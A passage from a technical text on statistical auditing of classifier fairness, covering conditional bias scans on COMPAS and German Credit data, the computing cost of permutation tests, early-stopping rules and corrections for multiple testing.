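3. Among the people who did not reoffend, fit a second model to the weighted outsiders that predicts whether someone with given attributes is flagged as high-risk.
4. Apply the second model to each class member to get an expected probability.

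The scan then searches the class members with the odds-multiplier score, using these expected probabilities in place of $\hat p_i$. If the auditor studies the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes/no decisions, the score uses a normal distribution. To compute the p-value, the auditor shuffles class membership and repeats the scan on each shuffle.

Each protected class needs its own permutation test, so the number of tests grows quickly. Boxer and colleagues treated every attribute value in the COMPAS data as a protected class and ran four kinds of scan on each, for a total of at least 56 tests. At the 5% level, about three of these would give a false alarm even if COMPAS were fair.

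### How well the conditional scan finds injected bias

To test the scan, Boxer and colleagues built 100 data sets from the attributes of the COMPAS defendants, with artificial outcomes and predictions. In each, they injected bias into a random subgroup of a random protected class. They measured the overlap between this subgroup and the one the scan returned as the number of people in both divided by the number in either.

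All four kinds of scan found subgroups that overlapped more with the biased subgroup than those found by two existing methods, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost. Separation scans did best when the researchers had shifted the predictions, and sufficiency scans did best when they had shifted the outcomes. The two existing methods came close when the bias affected the whole protected class, but they did poorly on small subgroups. Both are meant mainly for training or correcting classifiers, and Boxer and colleagues had to modify them for the comparison.

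The paper describes these results as higher detection power, but they measure overlap. The experiments do not show how often the permutation test rejects, with or without bias, so they do not establish whether shuffling class membership across the whole data set causes false alarms when the class differs from everyone else in its other attributes.

In another experiment, the researchers raised a subgroup's true and predicted risks together, so the predictions stayed accurate. The separation scans still flagged the subgroup. When members of a group reoffend more often, an accurate classifier predicts higher risks for them, and more of those who will not reoffend are above the threshold. A separation scan can't distinguish this from a classifier that exaggerates the group's risk.

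Sufficiency scans have the opposite blind spot. Suppose 40% of young men reoffend both inside and outside the protected class, but a classifier that uses only the audited attributes and class membership predicts 60% for those inside and 40% for those outside. Among young men, the prediction then provides no information about who will reoffend, so the second model should estimate a 40% rate for those in the class. This matches the observed rate, and the scan finds no bias. The original bias scan would compare the observed 40% with the predicted 60% and flag the error.

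### Findings on COMPAS and German Credit

Boxer and colleagues counted a defendant as high-risk if the COMPAS score was 5 or more. The table gives false positive rates, the shares of defendants who did not reoffend that COMPAS flagged as high-risk. The last column gives the average expected rate that the published score implies, assuming the same rate for everyone in the subgroup.

| Protected class | Highest-scoring subgroup | Rate in subgroup | Rate in matching subgroup | Score | Implied expected rate |
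|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Those charged with felonies (403) | 0.55 | 0.29 | 149.2 | 0.17 |
| Six or more priors | The whole class (349) | 0.66 | 0.26 | 125.5 | 0.26 |
| Black | Men (1,168) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 100.9 | 0.25 |
| Female | Those with six or more priors (40) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 46.9 | 0.13 |

COMPAS wrongly flagged 44% of Black men who did not reoffend, compared with 19% of other men who did not reoffend. For both sexes together, the rates were 42% and 20%, a gap that ProPublica's critics and defenders had already argued about. The gap for men is only three percentage points larger, so the search mainly showed that the known gap is concentrated among men. The published figures imply rates of roughly 35% for Black women and 23% for other women, a gap about half as large as the one for men.

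The sufficiency scans found no significant bias against Black defendants. This agrees with earlier work that found COMPAS's predictions about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, and with Zhang and Neill, who found no significant error along racial lines.

Age gave significant results of both kinds. Men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences reoffended at a rate of 35%, compared with 59% for younger men with similar numbers of offences. Among those flagged as high-risk, the rates were 52% and 67%. A high-risk label therefore overstates the older men's risk of reoffending relative to the younger men's. The bias scan found largely the same pattern, with COMPAS underestimating the risk for men under 25. The two papers used the same defendants, so their agreement shows that the methods are consistent but adds little new evidence about COMPAS.

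In the 2026 journal version, Boxer and colleagues also report significant intersectional biases, meaning biases against people who belong to two or more protected classes. They report these biases in a model trained on German Credit, a standard public data set of 1,000 loan applicants.

### When the expected values are wrong

Boxer and colleagues used logistic regression for both models in the conditional scan. They warn that the expected values are accurate only if both models are well specified, meaning that they have the right form for the data. The search makes any failure worse because it looks for the subgroup where actual and expected results differ most. They may differ there because the classifier is unfair to that subgroup or because the second model fits it badly.

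Boxer and colleagues' results for women suggest that their models do not fit the COMPAS data well, although they argue that the fit is good because the results agree with earlier research. COMPAS wrongly flagged 80% of the 40 women with six or more prior offences and 65% of the matching men. If the model's expected rate for these women had been 65%, the score would have been about 2. The published score of 46.9 requires an expected rate of around 13%. Differences in age, race and charge are unlikely to explain an expected rate so far below the men's 65%. A more plausible reason is that the model misestimated the effect of prior offences.

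A sufficiency scan for bias against men gave its top score, 31.2, to a subgroup of seven Native American men aged 25 or over, one of whom reoffended. The matching subgroup was two women, both of whom reoffended. The score was higher than the one for 246 young women who reoffended much less often than young men. A group of seven can score this high only if the model gave nearly all of them a very high probability of reoffending, typically above 99%. Logistic regression can give such extreme predictions when everyone in a category of the training data had the same outcome.

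The permutation test gives some protection against false alarms because the auditor refits the models on every shuffle. If the models also fit a category badly in the shuffled data, the shuffled maxima rise and the real maximum must be higher to be significant. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates during permutation can also make the test miss real bias. The protection is incomplete when the protected class has a different mix of attributes from everyone else, because shuffling removes that difference.

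The finding about Black men is more reliable, because it is based on 1,168 people and a large difference in the raw rates. Its size after adjustment is less certain. The published score implies an expected rate of about 25%, which reduces the gap from 25 percentage points to 19, and part of that adjustment depends on how the model treats prior offences. An auditor can check for such problems by comparing the second model's predictions with the actual rates among people outside the class, one attribute value at a time. If the model predicts 13% where the actual rate is 65%, the auditor should fix the model before running the scan.

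## Computing cost and ways to reduce it

The auditor has to repeat the whole search on every shuffle, so a test with 999 shuffles requires a thousand times as much computation as a single search. The test can take seconds or weeks, depending largely on how the auditor organises the counting.

### What the test costs

For $B$ shuffles and $C$ candidates, with a cost of $s$ for scoring one candidate on one data set, the total cost is

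$$(B+1) \times C \times s,$$

where the 1 stands for the search on the real data.

The simplest program scores a region by going through everyone in the data and checking whether they are inside it, so $s$ is the number of people. For the 206,418 mortgage applications, 2,000 squares and 999 shuffles, this comes to

$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 206{,}418 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{11}$$

checks. At 100 million checks a second, the test takes about 70 minutes, and 9,999 shuffles take more than 11 hours.

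### Reusing the counts

Nearly all of that work is repetition. A shuffle reassigns decisions among people but doesn't change their locations, so the auditor needs to determine who is in each square only once.

The applicants also share 50,647 locations, and everyone at a location is in the same squares. After each shuffle, the program can add up the approvals at each location, which takes 206,418 additions, and then add up the location totals in each square. If the average square covers 1% of the locations, the second step takes about 500 additions per square, or a million for all 2,000. The whole test then takes about 1.2 billion additions, plus 100 million checks at the start to match locations to squares. This is about 1/300 of the simple program's work and takes around 13 seconds at the same speed.

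A plain grid needs even less computation. Each applicant belongs to exactly one cell, so a single pass through them gives the count for every cell. The 100 by 50 grid contains 6.4 million rectangles made of these cells. To scan them without recounting the applicants in each one, the program can store, for each grid corner, the total for everything south-west of it. It can then find any rectangle's count by adding and subtracting four stored totals.

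Programmers often write the counting step as a matrix product. One matrix has a row for each candidate and a column for each location, with a 1 where the candidate contains the location. The other has a column for each shuffle, listing the approvals at each location. Their product contains the count for every candidate in every shuffle. In the mortgage example, the first matrix has about 100 million entries, but only a million are 1s, and a sparse matrix stores just those.

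Overlapping candidates can still require a lot of computation, even with reuse. In the method of Lettich and colleagues, a person with eight regular cells belongs to 255 combinations in each of 40 grids. With 10,000 such people, every shuffle takes about 100 million additions.

Shuffles don't depend on one another, so eight processors can finish nearly eight times as fast as one. Each processor needs its own stream of random numbers. If all eight start from the same seed and run 125 shuffles each, they produce the same 125 shuffles instead of 1,000 different ones. The program could then report a p-value of 0.001 when the smallest p-value 125 shuffles can support is 1/126, or about 0.008.

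### Searching all rectangles

Reuse isn't enough if the auditor wants to try every possible rectangle. According to Namjoo and colleagues, scoring all the rectangles one by one takes up to $n^5$ steps for $n$ locations. At a billion steps a second, one search of the mortgage data would take about ten million years. A better algorithm needs only about $n^2 \log n$ steps, which would take roughly 40 seconds, ignoring constant factors.

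Namjoo and colleagues also round the locations to an adaptive 100 by 100 grid. A search of 3,711 US regions, each represented by 50 points, then took 0.33 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for an earlier method that works with the regions' areas. At these speeds, searching 1,000 data sets would take five and a half minutes instead of 32 hours. Like fast subset scanning, the rounding may miss the best candidate, which can reduce the test's power somewhat, but it causes no extra false alarms if the auditor processes every data set the same way.

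### Studentising with a bootstrap

If a metric has no variance formula, the auditor needs a bootstrap to studentise the gap. With 1,000 bootstrap samples inside each of 1,000 shuffles, testing 2,000 candidates requires computing the gap about two billion times.

DiCiccio and colleagues use a shortcut that bootstraps only the real data. The numbers of bootstrap samples and shuffles are then added instead of multiplied, and the total falls to four million. DiCiccio and colleagues say that the estimated standard deviation is about the same either way.

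They don't mention that the shortcut treats the real data differently from the shuffles. The test is therefore no longer guaranteed to be exact under the strong null, and its false alarm rate is only approximately right. I expect the approximation to be worst in small subgroups, where the standard deviation can differ a lot from one shuffle to the next.

### Skipping groups that are too small

A small group can't provide strong evidence however badly the classifier treats it. Suppose $n$ of $N$ applicants are refused. The lowest p-value that a group of $x$ people can reach, when all of them are refused and $x$ is at most $n$, is

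$$\psi(x) = \binom{N-x}{n-x} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

In the 20-applicant example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.043 for a district of four people and 0.105 for a district of three, so a three-person district could never be significant at the 5% level, even if the auditor had chosen it in advance.

On a map, the auditor can skip small cells without changing the p-value, which depends only on how many shuffled maxima reach the real maximum, $T_{obs}$. A cell can't affect that count if its score would fall short of $T_{obs}$ even with every application refused or every application approved. The highest score on the mortgage grid was about 990, so the program can skip every cell with fewer than about 1,000 applications. It can also move on to the next shuffle as soon as any candidate reaches $T_{obs}$, because the remaining candidates can't change the count.

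These two shortcuts don't produce the full null distribution. An auditor still needs the actual maximum from each shuffle to set a threshold, such as the 9.6 on the mortgage map, for judging the other cells.

### Fast Westfall–Young algorithms

Researchers in pattern mining face the same problem on a larger scale. They search for combinations of yes/no attributes that are more common in one class than in another, and there may be trillions of them. Their standard correction, the Westfall–Young procedure, is a permutation test that uses the smallest p-value over all combinations instead of the largest score.

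An algorithm called FastWY made this practical by starting with the most common combinations and stopping when the rarer ones could no longer produce a smaller p-value. Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, improved on it with Westfall–Young light, which goes through the combinations once for all shuffles together:

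1. Shuffle the class labels $J$ times and store the results. Start with a lenient significance threshold, so that even small groups could pass.
2. Take the next combination and compute its p-value on every shuffle, updating each shuffle's smallest p-value so far.
3. If more than 5% of the shuffles now have a p-value at or below the threshold, make the threshold stricter until they don't. This raises the minimum size that a group needs to be significant.
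4. Skip every combination below that size, and continue until none are left.

Step 4 saves so much because adding a condition never makes a group larger. If there are too few women under 25, the program can also skip women under 25 who rent, and every other narrower group. The algorithm also doesn't have to compute exact results for the roughly 95% of shuffles whose smallest p-value isn't unusually low, because those results don't affect the threshold.

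Llinares López and colleagues compared Westfall–Young light with FastWY on 20 itemset problems, using 10,000 shuffles for each. Westfall–Young light was about 1,000 times faster on six problems, 100 times faster on three and ten times faster on five. FastWY ran out of memory on the other six. Searching for substructures in a data set of 600 enzymes took Westfall–Young light 3.6 hours, while FastWY had not finished after two weeks. The comparison looks fair, since the researchers first rewrote FastWY in a faster programming language, which made it at least 100 times faster.

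An auditor could use the algorithm directly when the outcome is yes/no and the subgroups are of the form "female, under 25, renter". It doesn't suit subgroups that allow several values of an attribute, or scores that depend on a fitted model. It also leaves out the 1 that the p-value formula adds for the real data, but with 10,000 shuffles this raises the false alarm rate only from 5% to 5.01%.

Some procedures for identifying the affected groups multiply the work again because they test every possible collection of groups, which means 1,048,575 tests for 20 groups. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) proves that, for a test based on the two largest statistics, 210 of these tests are enough to give the same answer.

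### Stopping when the verdict is settled

The auditor can also run fewer shuffles by stopping once the remaining ones can't change the result. In the 20-applicant example, about 21% of shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one. With 999 shuffles planned, the test can no longer reject at the 5% level once 50 of them have produced such a gap. This happens after about 235 shuffles, so the auditor can skip the other 760 or so.

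*AdaFCP* (2026), a method for detecting changes in industrial data, applies this idea in both directions. If $r$ of the first $q$ shuffles have reached the real value, the final p-value must lie between

$$\frac{1+r}{B+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+r+B-q}{B+1}.$$

The program stops when both limits are on the same side of $\alpha$. It always reaches the same decision as the full run, but it saves very few shuffles when the test rejects. With 499 shuffles planned, it can stop without rejecting once 25 shuffles reach the real value, but it needs at least 475 shuffles before it can reject.

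Julian Besag and Peter Clifford proposed a simpler rule in 1991. The auditor fixes a number $h$ and a limit $M$ on the number of shuffles, then shuffles until $h$ shuffled maxima have equalled or exceeded the real one or until $M$ shuffles are done. If the $h$-th such maximum comes at shuffle $\ell$, before the limit, the p-value is $h/\ell$. Otherwise the usual formula applies.

The rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$. If it takes $\ell$ or more shuffles to find $h$ that reach the real maximum, then fewer than $h$ of the first $\ell - 1$ shuffles reached it. The real maximum is therefore among the top $h$ of $\ell$ values, which are itself and the maxima from those $\ell - 1$ shuffles. For a fair classifier, this happens with probability at most $h/\ell$.

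With $h = 50$ and $M = 999$, the test always gives the same verdict at the 5% level as it would with 999 shuffles, but testing a fair classifier takes only 199 shuffles on average. With $h = 10$ the average falls to 56, but the p-value is less precise. For the 20 applicants, its standard error would be about 0.06, compared with 0.013 for 999 shuffles.

Such savings are most useful when every shuffle requires refitting a model, as in the conditional bias scan. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) applies a stopping rule based on Besag and Clifford's idea to such a test, which then typically needs far fewer refits than it would with a fixed number of shuffles.

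### Betting on the next shuffle

Besag and Clifford's rule never stops early to reject, so the auditor has to run all $M$ shuffles even when a classifier is so unfair that no shuffle comes close to the real maximum. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) makes early rejection possible by treating the test as a betting game.

The gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each shuffle on whether its maximum will be below the real one. Suppose $L$ of the first $t-1$ shuffled maxima have reached the real maximum. If the classifier is fair, the next one will do so with probability $(L+1)/(t+1)$. The game sets its payouts using this probability, so a gambler betting on a fair classifier has no expected profit, and the probability of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore reject fairness at the 5% level as soon as the gambler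 has 20 dollars.

The boldest strategy bets everything on "below" every time. It reaches 20 dollars after 19 straight wins, but a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. If the true p-value is 0.024, the gambler has a 37% chance of losing within 19 shuffles, so the test often misses real unfairness.

Fischer and Ramdas recommend more careful strategies. One of them, the binomial mixture, has a setting $c$ slightly below $\alpha$. After $T$ shuffles, $\ell$ of which reached the real maximum, the gambler has

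$$\frac{1 - F(\ell)}{c}$$

dollars, where $F(\ell)$ is the probability of at most $\ell$ heads in $T+1$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $c$. If no shuffle reaches the real maximum, the test rejects at the 5% level after 39 shuffles with $c = 0.04$, and after 77 with $c = 0.049$. The larger value takes longer but guarantees an eventual rejection for any true p-value below 0.049. Stricter levels cost more. At the 0.005 level used for the mortgage map, with $c = 0.004$, even the northern Californian cell would need 401 shuffles.

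The auditor can also give up when the gambler has less than $\alpha$ dollars left, and can stop or continue at any other time without raising the false alarm rate. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) extends the approach to many separate tests.

Fischer and Ramdas ran their betting strategies 1,000 times on data from a medical trial with 53 participants and a p-value of 0.026. The binomial mixture strategy used 147 shuffles on average and a simpler strategy used 85, and both rejected the null hypothesis in every run. Besag and Clifford's rule, with $h = 10$ and a maximum of 200 shuffles, used 200 on average and failed to reject in three runs. In simulations with up to 1,000 shuffles, the betting strategies had nearly the same power as Besag and Clifford's rule at the 5% level, but the binomial mixture lost more power at the 1% level.

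### Making the verdict repeatable

Axel Gandy's 2009 method limits how often two auditors with different seeds disagree about the same data, which none of these rules does. It keeps shuffling until it can give a verdict that has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of differing from the verdict of unlimited shuffling. The auditor chooses $\varepsilon$. *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) uses the method for a permutation test. However, the method may never stop if the true p-value is exactly $\alpha$, and the guarantee no longer holds if the auditor stops it by hand.

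Stoepker and Castro propose a method that the auditor can stop at any time. After each shuffle, it computes an upper limit for the true p-value and reports the lowest limit so far plus $\varepsilon$. The reported value never rises as the auditor adds shuffles, and the chance that it is ever below the true p-value is at most $\varepsilon$. But the method is conservative. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000 and none of 999 shuffles reaches the real maximum, it reports 0.018, while the usual formula gives 0.001.

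They compared several methods on an experiment with 20 plants, where the true p-value was 0.024, running each one 10,000 times:

| Method | Shuffles needed | Runs that wrongly failed to reject at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial mixture | 167 on average | 1.72% |
| Gandy's method, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 885 on average | None |
| Stoepker and Castro's method, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ | 1,821 on average | None |
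| Silva and Assunção's method | 20 million in nearly every run | 0.14% |

The last method, from 2018, needs so many shuffles because it limits the loss of power even when the true p-value is just below 0.05. Stoepker and Castro warn against choosing a method by speed, since each one guarantees something different. They also advise against reporting a p-value from the binomial mixture or Gandy's method, because it gives little information beyond whether the test rejected. An ordinary test with 999 shuffles would have failed here less than once in 100,000 runs, so Gandy's method saved little at this p-value. Its advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know beforehand how close the result will be to the threshold.

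Whichever rule the auditor uses, they must fix it before the first shuffle. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) makes the same point about a fixed number of shuffles, and shows that using more shuffles can lower the test's power. At the 5% level, the real maximum has to exceed every shuffled maximum whether there are 19 shuffles or 38. This is harder with 38, so the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2.6% and power falls too.

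### Estimating very small p-values from a curve

Early stopping doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a p-value is 0.001 or 0.00001. Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff (2010), in *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, point out that each extra decimal place requires ten times as many simulated data sets. They instead fit a Gumbel distribution to the simulated maxima and calculate the p-value from it.

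The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many random values well. *A genome-wide scan statistic framework for whole-genome sequence data analysis* uses it to set significance thresholds for genetic scans. The probability of a maximum above $x$ is

$$P(T > x) = 1 - \exp\left[-\exp\left(-\frac{x-\mu}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This distribution has mean $\mu + 0.577\beta$ and variance $\pi^2\beta^2/6$, so the auditor can estimate $\mu$ and $\beta$ from the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled maxima.

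Suppose 200 shuffled maps give maxima with a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The fitted Gumbel curve then has $\beta$ = 0.94 and $\mu$ = 4.66, and a maximum of 14 on the real map has a p-value of about 0.00005. Getting a p-value that small by counting would take more than 20,000 shuffles. *Data-driven inference for the spatial scan statistic* cites tests on circular clusters in which a Gumbel curve fitted to 100 random maps was as accurate as counting across 10,000 maps.

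The curve may be wrong in the tail, where the auditor has no data to check it against. With 200 maps, the standard deviation could easily be off by 0.1. In the example, the p-value would be 0.00002 if the standard deviation were 1.1 and 0.0001 if it were 1.3. That is a fivefold difference even if the Gumbel curve has exactly the right shape, which it may not. In the 20-applicant example, the largest gap can take only three values, so no smooth curve would fit. For the northern Californian cell, with its score of 990, the curve in the example would give a meaningless p-value with more than 450 zeros after the decimal point.

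The curve also lacks the permutation test's guarantee on false alarms. An auditor should decide whether a result is significant by counting the permutations that produce a statistic at least as large, and use the curve only to describe how far beyond the threshold the result lies.

### Choosing among the methods

The auditor should start with the methods that reduce computing time without changing the result. For the 2,000 mortgage squares, reusing counts brings the test down to seconds, so the auditor doesn't need to stop early or fit a curve. Those two methods are worth considering when a single search takes minutes.

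| Method | Saving | What the auditor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing counts | About 300 times less work for the mortgage squares | Some memory |
| Parallel shuffles | Nearly eight times faster with eight processors | Nothing, if the random numbers differ |
| Rounding locations to a grid | 0.33 seconds per search, against 114 for an earlier method | Possibly some power |
| Bootstrapping only the real data | About 2,000 computations per candidate instead of a million | Exactness under the strong null |
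| Skipping groups that can't reach the real maximum | Depends on group sizes | The full null distribution |
| Westfall–Young light | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times faster than FastWY | Subgroups with several values per attribute, and model-based scores |
| Besag and Clifford's rule ($h = 50$, $M = 999$) | 199 shuffles on average for a fair classifier | Precision in large p-values |
| Betting | 85 or 147 shuffles instead of 200 in one trial | A little power and an informative p-value |
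| Gandy's method | Large when the result is clear | A guaranteed end, and an informative p-value |
| Stoepker and Castro's method | Can stop at any time | Larger p-values, and often more shuffles |
| Gumbel curve | 100 maps instead of 10,000 in one set of tests | The guarantee on false alarms |

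## Choosing a correction for many tests

The permutation test on the largest disparity gives one p-value for the whole search. An auditor who wants a verdict on each district or subgroup has to correct for running many tests. Some corrections limit the chance of even one false finding, while others allow a few false findings as long as most are real.

### Correcting a list of p-values

Suppose the auditor has a p-value for each of $m = 10$ subgroups. The Bonferroni correction rejects the null hypothesis for every subgroup with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$. If the classifier treats $N$ of the subgroups fairly, the chance of at least one false finding is at most $N\alpha/m$, which is never more than $\alpha$. This holds however much the subgroups overlap.

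Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the one after that with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. It rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more, with the same guarantee. The chance that any of the $N$ fairly treated subgroups has a p-value of $\alpha/N$ or less is at most $\alpha$. If none does, Holm's method can't make a first false rejection, because its limit rises above $\alpha/N$ only after a false rejection.

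The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. It gives the $i$-th smallest p-value a limit of $i\alpha/m$, finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. For ten subgroups and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limits are:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
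|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

If the other four p-values are above 0.2, Bonferroni rejects two null hypotheses, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. If the fourth p-value were 0.022, above its limit, Benjamini–Hochberg would still reject five because the fifth p-value is within its limit.

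The false discovery rate is an average over many possible audits, including those that find nothing, so controlling it at 5% doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of the findings in a particular audit are false. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that if the classifier treats everyone fairly, every finding is false, and the false discovery rate equals the chance of making any finding. The guarantee also covers only the full list. If an auditor flags 100 subgroups and publicises the ten most shocking, most of the false findings could be among those ten.

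Overlap makes the false discovery rate harder to interpret. On the mortgage map, 700 of the 2,000 squares were significant, but they reduced to 28 that did not overlap. If Benjamini–Hochberg had flagged the same 700, it would have allowed an average of up to 35 false squares. Those 35 could be scattered over many separate places, so a large share of the places could be false even when few of the squares are.

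### Using the maximum for every candidate

The shuffled maxima from the permutation test can also give a verdict on each candidate. The auditor compares every candidate's own score, $s_j$, with the same set of maxima:

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge s_j\}}{B+1}.$$

This is the single-step maximum method. It amounts to using one threshold for all candidates, such as the value of 9.6 that 59 cells exceeded on the mortgage map.

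The step-down method of Westfall and Young does for the maximum what Holm does for Bonferroni:

1. Find the threshold from the maxima over all candidates, and reject every candidate that exceeds it.
2. Remove those candidates and recompute each shuffle's maximum over the rest, which can only lower the threshold.
3. Repeat until a step rejects nothing new.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, applies this to five car models, testing whether fuel economy is correlated with any of ten other variables. There are 120 ways to arrange five cars. At the 10% level, the correlation threshold was 0.931, and two variables exceeded it, at 0.953 and 0.941. Without those two, the threshold fell to 0.929, and none of the other eight variables reached it.

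In a large search the gain is usually small. Removing the 59 significant cells from the mortgage grid would leave 4,941 of the 5,000, so the shuffled maxima would hardly change.

Auditors can lower the threshold after looking at the results and still control the family-wise error rate. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) shows that each step has to control errors only on the assumption that all earlier rejections were correct. If an earlier one was wrong, the audit already contains a false finding, and further mistakes can't raise the family-wise error rate.

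Hemerik also compares the methods on 4,088 genes measured in 71 bacterial samples. The step-down maximum found 74 genes related to vitamin production, and Holm found 53. Part of the difference may be because Holm's p-values came from a formula instead of shuffles. Another permutation method, which limits the chance that more than 10% of the findings are false, flagged 201 genes. With 95% confidence, at least 181 of them are real findings. An auditor might well prefer this kind of bound to a false discovery rate, because it applies to the specific list of findings.

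### When the classifier does treat some groups unfairly

Weak control of the family-wise error rate applies only when the classifier treats every candidate fairly, whereas strong control applies whichever candidates it treats unfairly. An auditor who names groups needs strong control. For example, a procedure that flags every district whenever the largest disparity is significant has only weak control. With a fair classifier, it flags anything only 5% of the time, but if the classifier mistreats a single district, the procedure will usually flag all the others too.

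Bonferroni and Holm give strong control whenever the separate p-values are valid. The permutation maximum needs an extra condition, because the auditor shuffles everyone's decisions as if the classifier treated nobody unfairly. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) give the usual condition, subset pivotality, in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*. It requires that, for any set of candidates whose null hypotheses are true, the joint distribution of their p-values is the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. In other words, unfairness in one place must not change how much chance variation the auditor sees elsewhere. The condition is sufficient for strong control but not necessary.

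A comparison with a reference district can violate it. Suppose the bank approves 50% of the 1,000 applicants in the reference district, 50% of the 1,000 in District B, and 95% of the 8,000 in District C. The null hypothesis is true for B and false for C. Shuffling all 10,000 decisions gives each district an approval rate near 86%, where rates vary less by chance than they do near 50%. The gap between B and the reference district has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points in the real data but only 1.6 in the shuffles, so a test based on the raw gap would flag B about one time in six instead of one in 20. Studentising the gap largely solves this in large samples. The auditor can also shuffle only the two districts in each comparison and apply Holm to the resulting p-values.

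The problem mostly disappears when the auditor compares each district's approval rate with the rate everywhere else. A district's score then depends only on the decisions and on who lives there. Meinshausen and colleagues show that the condition holds in settings like this, where each test uses one shared variable and one of its own. It holds exactly when the districts are separate and the applicants are randomly sampled.

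It can fail for overlapping groups. A bank might approve women and people under 25 each at the average rate, while favouring young men and older women. The decisions then depend on the combination of sex and age but not on either alone, so the shuffles misrepresent how the two gaps vary together. Each gap still has the right null distribution on its own, so the effect on the error rate should usually be small.

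Strong control also doesn't guarantee that the unfairness found in each flagged group is specific to that group. If a bank mistreats women everywhere, women in District A are worse off than other applicants, so flagging them is not a false finding, even if the district has no effect. Geneticists have the same problem. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* points out that an ordinary permutation test gives extreme p-values to any combination that includes one variant with a strong effect, and uses a conditional permutation instead.

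### What overlap does to Bonferroni

Suppose twenty loan applicants stand in a row, and the bank refuses ten of them. An auditor treats every window of four neighbours as a candidate region, which gives 17 overlapping windows, and finds one in which the bank refused all four applicants.

For a window chosen in advance, the probability is the same as for District A, 8,008/184,756, or 0.043. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by 17, giving 0.737.

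The exact probability that at least one window is wholly refused is much lower. The ten approved applicants leave 11 gaps where refused applicants can stand, counting both ends of the row. A wholly refused window exists whenever some gap holds at least four of them. If four stand in a particular gap, the other six can be spread over the 11 gaps in $\binom{16}{6} = 8{,}008$ ways. Adding this up for all the gaps counts an arrangement twice if two gaps hold four or more. There are 55 pairs of gaps, and for each pair the remaining two refused applicants can be placed in $\binom{12}{2} = 66$ ways. Three such gaps would need 12 refusals. The probability is therefore

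$$\frac{11 \times 8{,}008 - 55 \times 66}{184{,}756} = \frac{84{,}458}{184{,}756} = 0.457.$$

A permutation test on the maximum would give this value, apart from random error from sampling the shuffles. Bonferroni gives a value that is too high because it counts an arrangement once for each window filled with refusals. Five refusals in a row fill two windows, and ten in a row fill seven. Treating the 17 windows as independent would give 0.529, which is also too high.

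With the five separate districts, the Bonferroni p-value was 0.217 and the exact one was 0.213. Bonferroni is therefore only slightly conservative when candidates don't overlap, but here, where they do, its p-value is 1.6 times the exact one.

The difference can be far greater in larger searches. The 2,000 mortgage squares consist of 20 squares around each of 100 centres. If all the squares around a centre always had the same p-value, and different centres were independent, the significance threshold for each square could be about 0.0005, compared with 0.000025 under Bonferroni. In practice, p-values around the same centre differ, so the gain is probably smaller.

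Meinshausen and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows, the permutation threshold becomes as good as any single threshold that controls the family-wise error rate. Their proof assumes that the tests form many independent blocks and that few null hypotheses are false. Small areas on a large map may come close to meeting these assumptions, but subgroups defined by attributes usually don't, since "women" overlaps with almost every subgroup defined by age or income.

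### How many shuffles each correction needs

The smallest p-value that $B$ shuffles can give is $1/(B+1)$, so a correction that requires very small p-values may need many shuffles. For 2,000 regions at the 5% level, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most $0.05/2{,}000 = 0.000025$, which takes at least 39,999 shuffles, however unfair the classifier is. Holm needs as many for its first rejection. For the 923,521 subgroups from four five-valued attributes, the minimum is more than 18 million shuffles.

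The maximum statistic can reject with 19 shuffles, however many candidates there are, because the auditor tests a single number. In the car example, which had only 120 arrangements, the smallest separate p-value was 1/60. Bonferroni and Holm multiply this by ten and get 0.17, so they could not reject anything at the 10% level, while the maximum method rejected two null hypotheses.

Benjamini–Hochberg is in between. With 999 shuffles and 2,000 regions, it can't reject anything unless at least 40 regions have the minimum p-value of 0.001. So it could miss a classifier that treats one district extremely badly but find one that treats 50 districts badly.

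The limit applies only to p-values that come from counting shuffles. For simple approval rates, the auditor can calculate each region's exact p-value with the formula used for District A. Running 39,999 shuffles would take about nine minutes at the speed estimated earlier for the mortgage squares. The limit matters most when each shuffle requires fitting a model or running a bootstrap.

### What audit tools use

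The meval toolbox runs a studentised permutation test for each subgroup and applies Holm's correction. In meval, each subgroup has its own comparison group and the metric can be almost anything. Holm's correction suits this design because it requires only the p-values and makes no assumption about how they depend on one another.

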